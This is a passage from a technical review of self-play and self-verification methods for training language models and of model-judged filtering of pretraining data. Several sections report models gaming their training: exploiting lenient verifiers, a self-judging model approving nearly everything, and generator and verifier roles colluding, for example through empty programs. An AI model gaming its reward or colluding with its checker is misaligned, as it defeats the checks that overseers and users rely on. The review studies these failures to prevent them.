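2. A program discards malformed tasks and gets a reference answer for each of the others, either by calculation or from a model.
3. The solver attempts each task several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the reference.
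4. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, which may be one model with two prompts or two separate copies.

### Why middling difficulty earns the most

If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and zero when the solver always or never succeeds, in which case the task contributes nothing to training. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, cite a bound that makes this more precise:

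$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S^*)\ge\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the current solver and $S^*$ is the best solver that training could reach with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $S$. The guaranteed minimum distance between them is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, so R-Zero rewards its proposer with $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$. This reward is 1 for a task solved half the time, 0.6 for one solved 30% of the time, and 0.2 for one solved 90% of the time.

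A lower bound doesn't prove that a success rate of one half is the best target, and other systems use different targets. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) gives a task a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, but gives no reward if the solver succeeds on all of its attempts or none of them. With eight attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which peaks at a success rate of about 26%. It falls for harder tasks because the solver more often fails every attempt.

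### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from a description and some examples. Python checks each answer, using extra examples to test the programs.

Running a program can be easy even when working out its input from its output is hard, so the proposer can set tasks that it couldn't solve itself. The system also runs each program twice in Python and rejects it if the outputs differ. The labels should therefore stay almost perfectly accurate however hard the tasks become, though a correctly labelled task may still not be useful for training.

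Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models specialized in programming, then tested them on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.0% to 40.7% for the 3B model, from 40.2% to 50.4% for the 7B model and from 40.1% to 53.3% for the 14B model. The 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated questions. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model had leveled off even though it was trained with exact answers.

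Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, so the Qwen models' larger gains may be partly due to their tendency to improve under almost any reward.

Training the proposer to choose the right difficulty contributed little. A general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method and to 45.4% when only the solver was trained. It reached 43.8% when the proposer could not see earlier tasks, which suggests that variety in the tasks mattered more.

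### R-Zero: a vote supplies the answers

R-Zero's proposer writes mathematics questions, and its solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero uses the most common answer as the label, without running Python to check it. The $p$ in the proposer's reward is therefore the share of answers that match the label, whether or not the label is correct.

This pushes the proposer towards questions on which the vote is least reliable. A question receives no reward if the solver gives the same answer all ten times, while an ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly can receive the maximum. Each round has 8,000 candidate questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

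The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks, and how many of the labels were right according to two stronger models.

| Round | Benchmark score (%) | Labels right, according to GPT-4o (%) | Labels right, according to Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79 | 71 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63 | 49 |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42 |

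Most of the improvement came in the first round, which trained the solver for only 15 steps. The questions did get harder, since the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

Fresh questions also seem to have kept the gap from closing. On the first round's questions, single answers from the untrained model were right 48% of the time and the voted labels 79%, a gap of 31 points. On the third round's questions, single answers from the second-round solver were right 45% of the time and the labels 63%, a gap of 18 points. This comparison assumes that each round's labels came from the solver as it stood before that round, as in the training procedure. The samples had only 200 questions each, and GPT-4o may share some of the solver's errors. Even so, a sizable gap remained when the benchmark score had almost stopped rising.

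Falling label accuracy can't be the only cause of the decline in round four. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6B model got worse after its first round, when 71% of its labels were right. The 4B model had equally accurate labels in its first round and kept improving until its label accuracy fell to 49%. They suspect that a loss of variety, or the model's reinforcement of its own biases, also contributed.

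Results were worse when one model played both roles. The benchmark score peaked at 47.3% in the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth, and the labels were less accurate in every round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from running Python code, so a bias shared by proposer and solver can't corrupt them.

### The same votes with more varied questions

R-Zero penalizes questions whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch. The penalty can miss a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that has been rewritten to be about cars and wheels, or one that is repeated unchanged in a later round. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of repetition increased during training even as the penalty fell.

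The method still uses majority votes as labels. It translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then penalizes the proposer if the program resembles others from the current or earlier rounds. The solver also trains on some earlier questions. With the same 4B model, the benchmark score reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. R-Zero's score had fallen back almost to that of the untrained model by the fifth round.

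Repetitive questions therefore probably caused part of R-Zero's decline. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of repetition, because practice on old questions may itself steady training and the more varied questions may also have received better labels. Li and colleagues also used two outside models to write and compare the programs, so the training loop was not fully self-contained.

### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

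In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer and eliminated almost all errors in judging answers by using Lean to check proofs. They gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B a fixed set of 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one. The solver made eight attempts at every theorem.

The proposer's reward had two factors. The first was higher for difficult theorems that the solver sometimes proved. The second was a score from a "guide", a frozen copy of the original model that judged whether the new theorem was relevant to the target and cleanly stated.

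After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the targets than a 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could in four attempts. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target by then. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a better baseline, and the method's projected ceiling was 7% higher than the baseline's. The method also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved, although it ran for twice as long.

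Changing one part at a time showed several ways to stall with a sound checker:

- With a frozen proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, and the supply of useful practice shrank. DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed proposer when it trains on a particular problem.
- When the proposer could not see the unsolved targets and had no guide, it wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but practice on them gave no improvement over the baseline.
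- Without the guide alone, over 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets. The solver could prove more of them, but they taught it less.
- With a different training algorithm, the solver's answers lost variety. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from.

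Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. The guide's assessment of a theorem's worth relied partly on human judgment, since Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions by reading generated theorems and looking for flaws. The guide's measured benefit was modest, with a projected ceiling of 67.1% of targets compared with 65.5% without it.

### INFUSER: problems from textbooks

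*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these loops plateau when extra data no longer adds structure that the solver can learn. One remedy it proposes is to bring in information from outside.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, do this with 12,260 passages from science textbooks. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with a reference answer, which nothing checks for correctness. Its reward estimates how much the question would help the solver, instead of how hard it is:

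$$s=\cos\big(\nabla J(\theta),\,\Gamma\big).$$

$\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to move the solver's weights $\theta$ so that it does better on 800 science questions with known answers. $\Gamma$ is the direction in which training on the new question would move them. A positive score means the question should help. Calculating the score takes less compute than training on each question and measuring the result. He and colleagues describe another method, CPMobius, that rewards a proposer for actual changes in the solver's performance.

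After 100 rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had improved from 34.4% to 40.6% on general reasoning and from 26.1% to 31.5% on mathematics and physics. On the same mathematics and physics tests, R-Zero reached 28.5% and Absolute Zero 30.3%. When the proposer was frozen, the mathematics score rose by 2.6 points instead of 7.2.

The proposer's scores fell close to zero within about 20 rounds but rose again when Chen and colleagues froze the solver, which suggests that the proposer had not saturated. In normal training, the solver learns from useful questions immediately, so similar questions soon become less useful. The questions also seem to have become harder while remaining answerable, since GPT-5.4's lead over the untrained 8B model on them grew from 5 to 14 points over 90 rounds.

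Much of INFUSER's improvement came from the 800 labeled questions, so its training is not a closed loop. A solver trained directly on those questions scored 38.4% on other questions from the same collection, compared with 39.2% for INFUSER. In a test with a 4B model, using only 100 or 200 labeled questions gave worse results than freezing the proposer.

### What AlphaZero had

AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, is the precedent usually cited for sustained improvement without human examples. It learned chess and shogi as well as Go by self-play.

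The rules of a game like chess define every legal move, so self-play can't produce an ambiguous or malformed position. They also settle the result of every finished game, however strong the players become, whereas a majority vote is less reliable on harder questions.

In self-play, the opponent also improves as the player does. A player facing a copy of itself has an even chance of winning, so the difficulty stays moderate without a special reward. A player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better. A proposer has easier ways to raise the difficulty, such as ambiguous wording or a long chain of "or"s, because its reward depends on the solver's success rate, not on the quality of the problem.

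Proof checkers and code interpreters give language models exact rules and results, but they don't provide an opponent of this kind. Even in a game, players eventually stop learning from self-play if the game is simple enough. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither can learn anything more from the result.

### Running out of problems or of judgment

A loop can therefore stop improving because it has no useful problems left or because it can no longer judge the answers. The Lean experiment with a frozen proposer is the clearest case of running out of useful problems, since the checker stayed reliable throughout. R-Zero generated new and harder questions in every round, but its labels became less accurate, and R-Diverse suggests that R-Zero's questions were also too repetitive. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a study with a similar conclusion, in which self-play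 collapsed by default if either the selection of training data or the grounding of the reward failed.

The two causes call for different remedies. The solver needs different tasks if it gets nearly all of its current ones right every time, or none of them. A better verifier won't make a mastered problem useful again. If the solver's reward keeps rising while its accuracy on fresh questions with known answers falls, it needs a better verifier, because more problems won't correct a biased vote.

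## Training experiments that improve the verifier too

A verifier that stays the same can become useless as the generator improves, because the generator stops making the mistakes that the verifier catches, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes pass. Training then rewards those mistakes and makes them more common. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the generator had become stronger. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 74%. If it rejects only 17%, filtering raises accuracy to just 52%. The gap has then almost closed, even though half of the model's answers are still wrong.

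The kind of verifier error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately degraded verifiers and measured its true score with an exact checker. The model exploited verifiers that wrongly approved behavior it could produce. With an out-of-date verifier that scored answers too low, the true score still rose from 0.73 to between 0.84 and 0.88, about as much as with the exact checker.

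The obvious remedy is to keep training the verifier, and Sun and colleagues' solver–verifier equations predict that both roles improve further when the verifier learns faster. But this training requires labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tests the easiest labels to obtain, the verifier's own verdicts, in a model that generates images. After each round of 2,000 training steps, the researchers updated the verifier on new images that it had labeled itself. Its agreement with an outside panel recovered briefly after each update and then fell again. Over five rounds, its peak correlation with the panel dropped from 0.50 to 0.19.

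### Learning to find errors from reference solutions

An answer key can teach a verifier whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan exploit the fact that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution until it sees a correct one. Their method trains the verifier in four steps:

1. The generator attempts a problem.
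2. The verifier, which sees only the problem and the attempt, writes a verdict and an explanation of any error.
3. The same model reads this feedback with a reference solution added to its prompt. In this "teacher" role, it assigns its own probabilities to each next token.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

The trained verifier then works without reference solutions in a refinement loop. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds.

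Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B in both roles and selected problems it rarely solved. The "hard" set contained problems it solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and the "hardest" set contained those it never solved in 32 attempts. On the hardest science questions, a single new attempt was right 1.5% of the time. Refinement raised this to 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. On the hard science questions, the three figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%.

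The gains were smaller in mathematics. On the hard set, accuracy after refinement was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Two simpler ways of training the verifier did worse. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and training it to imitate the teacher's feedback did not help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that imitation gives the verifier no practice at continuing its own feedback.

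Part of the benefit came from the verifier's explanations rather than its verdicts. With every verdict replaced by the correct one, the untrained verifier's explanations still raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points, compared with a message that only reported an error. The trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2 points. The generation–verification gap leaves out this benefit because it measures only how well a verifier selects among answers the model has already written.

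### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan next trained a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. In "verifier-in-the-loop training", the generator goes through the whole refinement loop with the trained verifier, which stays frozen, and earns a reward if its final answer matches the answer key.

Even with no verifier at test time, the generator's first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The model could therefore still learn from these problems after its earlier plateau, although the same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain.

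A likely reason is that feedback makes successes common enough to learn from. For example, if feedback raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%.

An ablation tested how much the reference solutions contributed. The figures cover the hard and hardest problems together:

| Generator training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds of refinement (%) |
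|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR until it converged | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Refinement loop with the generator's own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Refinement loop with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The generator's own feedback, without reference solutions at any stage, produced about four fifths of the improvement in first attempts, so most of that improvement came from practice at revising. The better verifier mattered more after many rounds of refinement. Every run used correct final answers for its reward, so none was a closed loop.

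The experiment also included only one round of verifier training, followed by one round of generator training. Wu and Raghunathan suggest repeating this cycle, since a better generator would produce harder errors for the next verifier to learn from. They did not test whether a second verifier would make the generator improve again.

### A proof verifier and a check on its criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did repeat the cycle, using proofs in ordinary language, which have no answer key. Mathematicians first graded proofs that a model had written: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Reinforcement learning then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' grade and $s'$ is the predicted grade.

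Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right grade earned the full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the verifier's grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

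The average score for criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted grades as accurately as before. But these scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so some of the increase could be reward hacking. The meta-verifier was at least trained on expert grades, unlike the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

The generator had to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier's grade for the proof counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment counted for 24%. If the verifier gave a proof 0, the generator earned nothing for calling it perfect but up to 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned up to 1. Without this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors.

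Grading by hand became slower as the proofs improved, because the remaining errors were more subtle. Shao and colleagues gradually automated it. At first, the verifier analyzed each proof several times to suggest possible errors to the human graders. Later, the meta-verifier checked those suggestions, and a program assigned the grade:

- If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest grade that any analysis had given, the proof received that grade.
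- If no analysis contained a confirmed error, the proof received a 1.
- In unclear cases, the program discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgment.

These labels can be better than the verifier's ordinary verdicts because they use more computation. If one analysis finds a subtle error 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is 96%. Training then teaches the verifier to find such errors in fewer attempts, much as sharpening does for a generator. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs with only that kind of error get a 1 however many analyses the verifier runs. The verifier then trains on those proofs as examples of correct work.

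The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analyzed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs, so these results are good evidence that the verifier can recognize correct proofs of hard problems. A comparison with other companies' models on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. All these results are for the final model, so they don't show how much it gained from the training rounds without human labels.

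### Joint and separate training

Learning to check solutions can itself make a model better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares five ways of dividing training between the two tasks, using reference answers for both. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Training | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
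|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Checking first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating between them | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7B model also used about a quarter as many tokens per answer. But some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so a control run with random correctness labels would help show how much the checking itself contributed.

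The paper argues that training a model to check solutions also makes it better at solving problems, but that training it to solve problems doesn't make it better at checking. The evidence for the second claim is weaker for the 7B model than for the 1.5B model. When the 1.5B model judged another model's solutions, its accuracy was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to check. For the 7B model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so both kinds of training helped almost equally.

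Mixing the two tasks in every training step worked better in programming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, using unit tests to determine the correct verdicts. They preferred comparisons because scores given to programs individually tend to cluster near the maximum. On one problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 programs full marks when only four were correct.

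For each problem, the jointly trained model made four attempts to solve it and four to verify solutions, while a model trained only to write programs made eight attempts to solve it. Joint training raised first-attempt accuracy over the other model's by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on three benchmarks.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the verifier needs up-to-date examples. They trained a second model on both tasks, but it learned to check programs that the original model had written before training began. It did worse on every benchmark than the model that learned to check its own current programs. This fits the idea that a verifier becomes less effective unless it is trained on the generator's latest mistakes. The runs were only 150 steps long, so they don't show how long the advantage would last.

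### Training both roles without labels

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained a model to both generate and verify solutions without giving it any correct answers. The model solves each problem 32 times and takes the majority answer as the label. It then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and the program drops the problem unless the model judges most of them correct. To train the verifier, they treat the majority answer as right and the least common answer as wrong.

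With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting alone gave an average first-attempt accuracy of 33.1% on four benchmarks. Adding the verifier raised this to 36.9% when the verifier was trained too, but only to 33.4% when it wasn't, so almost all of the verifier's benefit depended on training it.

A verifier can learn to reject majority answers even when its training labels treat every one as correct. A plausible explanation is that it learns general signs of bad reasoning from the easy cases and then detects them in confident mistakes. During training, the share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right ones.

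Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, use the level of agreement among answers to decide whether the generator or the verifier supplies the label. When at least 60% of answers agree, the majority answer trains both the generator and the verifier. When fewer than 40% agree, the verifier chooses among the five most common answers, and the program skips the problem if none passes. In between, the majority answer trains only the generator. The method also rewards correct solutions of unusual length to keep the answers varied.

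In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 competition problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for majority voting and 45.6% for training with true labels.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with a frozen verifier. Its error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the error rate of the verifier that kept training fell close to zero. On AIME 2025, training with the frozen verifier gave a pass@1 of 9.8% and a pass@16 of 28.8%, compared with 18.2% and 47.0% with the trained one.

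The overall error rate may make the trained verifier look better than it was. Li and colleagues also report a false-positive ratio of about 0.6. If this means the verifier accepted about 60% of wrong answers, its overall error rate could still be low as long as most answers were right.

Much of the method's advantage over voting also depended on the length reward. On five benchmarks, average accuracy was 35.8% with neither the verifier nor the length reward, 37.0% with only the verifier and 42.3% with both. The verifier alone raised the average by only 1.2 points and lowered accuracy on two of the benchmarks, though it and the length reward may reinforce each other.

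By contrast, freezing the verifier helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with deliberately corrupted verdicts, where it prevented nearly all of a 13-point loss. Label quality probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues' unfrozen verifier kept learning from bad verdicts, while Li and colleagues' learned mostly from problems where the majority was likely to be right. Continued training helps when the new labels are better than the verifier's current judgment. Otherwise, it spreads the verifier's mistakes.

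### Collusion between the two roles

When one model both generates and judges answers, it can earn more reward by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions, using its own verdicts on whether its answers met a list of requirements as the reward. The model learned to approve almost everything. Its measured reward rose, but its accuracy on a benchmark with exact rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. To stabilize training, Dash and colleagues added examples with known labels and a penalty for approving answers that fail the requirements.

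A verifier can also learn to reject everything. Pan and colleagues saw this when they used majority-vote labels in an earlier method that trains a model to check and revise its answers without balancing right and wrong examples. Solutions that reached the majority answer were similar, while the others contained many different mistakes, and the verifier learned to recognize only the mistakes. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

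True labels don't prevent collusion either. Singh and colleagues found that a generator can learn to write empty programs, which teach the model nothing useful, because the verifier earns a high reward for correctly identifying them as wrong. To prevent this, they trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. They also gave no reward for scores near the middle of the scale, because the verifier could otherwise get half the reward every time by scoring every program 0.5.

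These failures are fairly easy to notice, since the verdicts become uniform or the programs empty. Mistakes that the generator and verifier share are harder to detect. A model may repeat a false theorem as generator and accept it as verifier while still approving a normal share of answers overall. Jin and colleagues found that models are already more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Balanced data and penalties for leniency don't address this, because neither shows which approvals are wrong.

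A fixed test with known answers can reveal some of these blind spots. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make test pairs by inserting one flaw, such as an unsupported claim, into a response. They then choose the verifier that does best on its worst category of flaw, so one that picks the better response 80%, 80% and 75% of the time in three categories beats one that scores 95%, 95% and 50%, despite a lower average. They rewrite a verifier program without training any weights, but the same test could monitor a trained verifier, though it would miss any kind of flaw left out of it.

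### Whether joint training sustains improvement

The case for joint training depends on how long it has run and what information it receives from outside the model:

| Experiment | Source of verifier labels | Source of generator reward | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions and answers | Answer key | One cycle |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then automatic labels | Trained verifier | Several rounds, the last two without human labels |
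| Singh and colleagues | Unit tests | Unit tests | 150 steps |
| *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* | Reference answers | Reference answers | 1,000 steps |
| Pan and colleagues | Majority votes | Majority votes, filtered by the verifier | Two passes through the data |
| Li and colleagues | Majority votes and the verifier's own choices | Majority votes and the verifier's choices | One pass through the data |

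In the direct comparisons, a verifier works better when it keeps learning from the generator's current answers, at least when its labels are mostly right. These results support the claim that joint training makes improvement last longer. There is much less support for the claim that improvement can continue indefinitely, because most of the experiments were short or covered only one cycle.

The runs without labels are especially hard to extrapolate because Pan and colleagues stopped after two passes through the MATH dataset, and Shafayat and colleagues saw majority voting collapse on MATH only after more than two. Li and colleagues give better evidence that training the verifier delays collapse. The share of correct rewards fell to about 40% in their runs with voting alone but stayed around 80% with the trained verifier. Even so, their 8B model averaged 44.4%, compared with 50.6% when it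 was trained with true labels.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closest to a sustained cycle, and its later rounds show that a verifier can take over labeling that experts used to do. But the verifier learned from those experts what counts as a good proof, and their spot checks gave some protection against errors it shared with the generator. Showing that the cycle keeps working without experts would require measuring both the generator and the verifier after each automatic round, using new expert-graded proofs kept out of training.

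## Model-judged data in the training of released models

Companies that release language models use other models to judge training data on a much larger scale than the research experiments do. They do this in pretraining to choose which web pages a new model learns from. They also do it in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, to choose which answers to reinforce. Their technical reports are good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence of how much it helps, because developers building a product usually change several things at once.

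Filtering the web isn't self-improvement, because people wrote most of it, but the definition of the gap still applies if $f$ stands for the web instead of a model. Filtering helps if the pages that pass are better to learn from, on average, than the pages available. Judging web pages is also easier for a model than grading its own output, because the mistakes in them are mostly other writers'.

### A small classifier that imitates a large model

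Having a large model read the whole web would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling a single collection, FineWeb-Edu, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Developers therefore use a large model to grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict the grades and run it on all the pages.

FineWeb-Edu is itself a product of this method. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used it on data that they did not release. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, then tested it in public at scale. They started from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text that they had cleaned with simple rules:

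1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 random pages for educational value, from 0 to 5.
2. A small language model turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. A linear regression learned to predict Llama's grade from the embedding, using 410,000 of the pages.
3. The resulting classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time.
4. Penedo and colleagues kept the pages with a rounded score of at least 3.

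This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the collection. A cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

The grading prompt adds up points one at a time, a format borrowed from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and a third point for introducing key concepts from a school curriculum. The prompt focuses on school-level knowledge to keep Llama from favoring highly technical pages. Researchers still use this prompt, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changes only the line that names the page's language. A narrow question seems to work better than a broad one, since *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that language models graded "overall quality" inconsistently.

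On the 50,000 remaining pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% at the cutoff. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama would also have kept, and recall, the share of pages Llama would have kept that the classifier also kept. If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have rejected 18% of the pages the classifier kept. The test treats Llama's grades as correct, so it can't show whether the grades were any good.

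Penedo and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Model size and token count were the same, so the difference comes from the filter.

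These benchmarks test the kind of knowledge that the grading prompt specified, and Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff partly by benchmark results. Filtering made the model trained on FineWeb-Edu better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and ordinary web pages.

The experiment was also too small to run out of good pages. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Getting that many tokens from FineWeb-Edu alone would take about 25 passes through it, and at some point training on a new but mediocre page helps more than repeating a good one.

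### What the judge prefers

A filter like this reproduces the preferences of the model that graded the sample. Penedo and colleagues found that their filter favored pages on education, history and politics, and cut back on pages about business, law, film and travel.

The classifier also responds to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their classifier scores in all 26 subject areas. When people graded pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. With that difference, a page the model scored 3 would get about 2.2 from a person and fail. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so people and the model probably disagree less on ordinary pages.

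*It's All Training* (2026) ran the classifier on 100 documents from each of several collections. Wikipedia text averaged 1.64 and a fully synthetic collection averaged 2.23, both below the cutoff of 3. The synthetic documents consist of a question, reasoning and an answer, so they may deserve higher scores for teaching. But the classifier may also give higher scores to the way language models explain things. If so, filters will let through more model-written text as it spreads across the web.

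Developers reuse each other's grades, which spreads one judge's preferences across many models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers used quality tiers that Nvidia had assigned to web pages. They repeated the top tier several times and left out the medium tier.

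*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia's classifiers mistakenly gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, including advertisements and everyday conversations. Nvidia's researchers noticed only after training had begun. The German–English model also used translated pages from Nvidia's collections, though Nvidia may have removed the uninformative ones before release.

Some developers add filters to make up for the first one. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes a classifier for finding rare but valuable facts in pages of medium to low quality, trained on labels written by a language model and on Wikipedia entries. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse.

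### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Since good pages are scarce, developers increasingly have a model rewrite web pages, for example as textbook passages or as questions with answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. Nvidia used to rewrite only its top tier of pages, and gained 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano by also rewriting the second tier.

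Rewording a good page can let a model keep learning from it for longer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared three ways of training an early version of its trillion-parameter model *Kimi K2* (2025) on the same encyclopedia text. Ten passes through the original gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ten passes through one reworded version gave 27.4%, and one pass through each of ten reworded versions gave 28.9%. Most of the benefit came from the first rewording, and Moonshot reworded its other large collections at most twice.

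Rewriting can also make poor pages useful for training. The developers of a small German model tested this in *From Data to Device* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B rewrite 84 billion tokens of pages with low educational scores as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on originals with higher scores, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality originals. This result is more convincing evidence than a rise in classifier scores, which rewording alone can produce.

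Source quality still matters a little. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a data-curation company mixed good web pages with rewritten ones. Average benchmark accuracy was 49.2% when the rewritten pages came from good sources and 48.6% when they came from poor ones, even though the good sources overlapped with the web pages in the mix.

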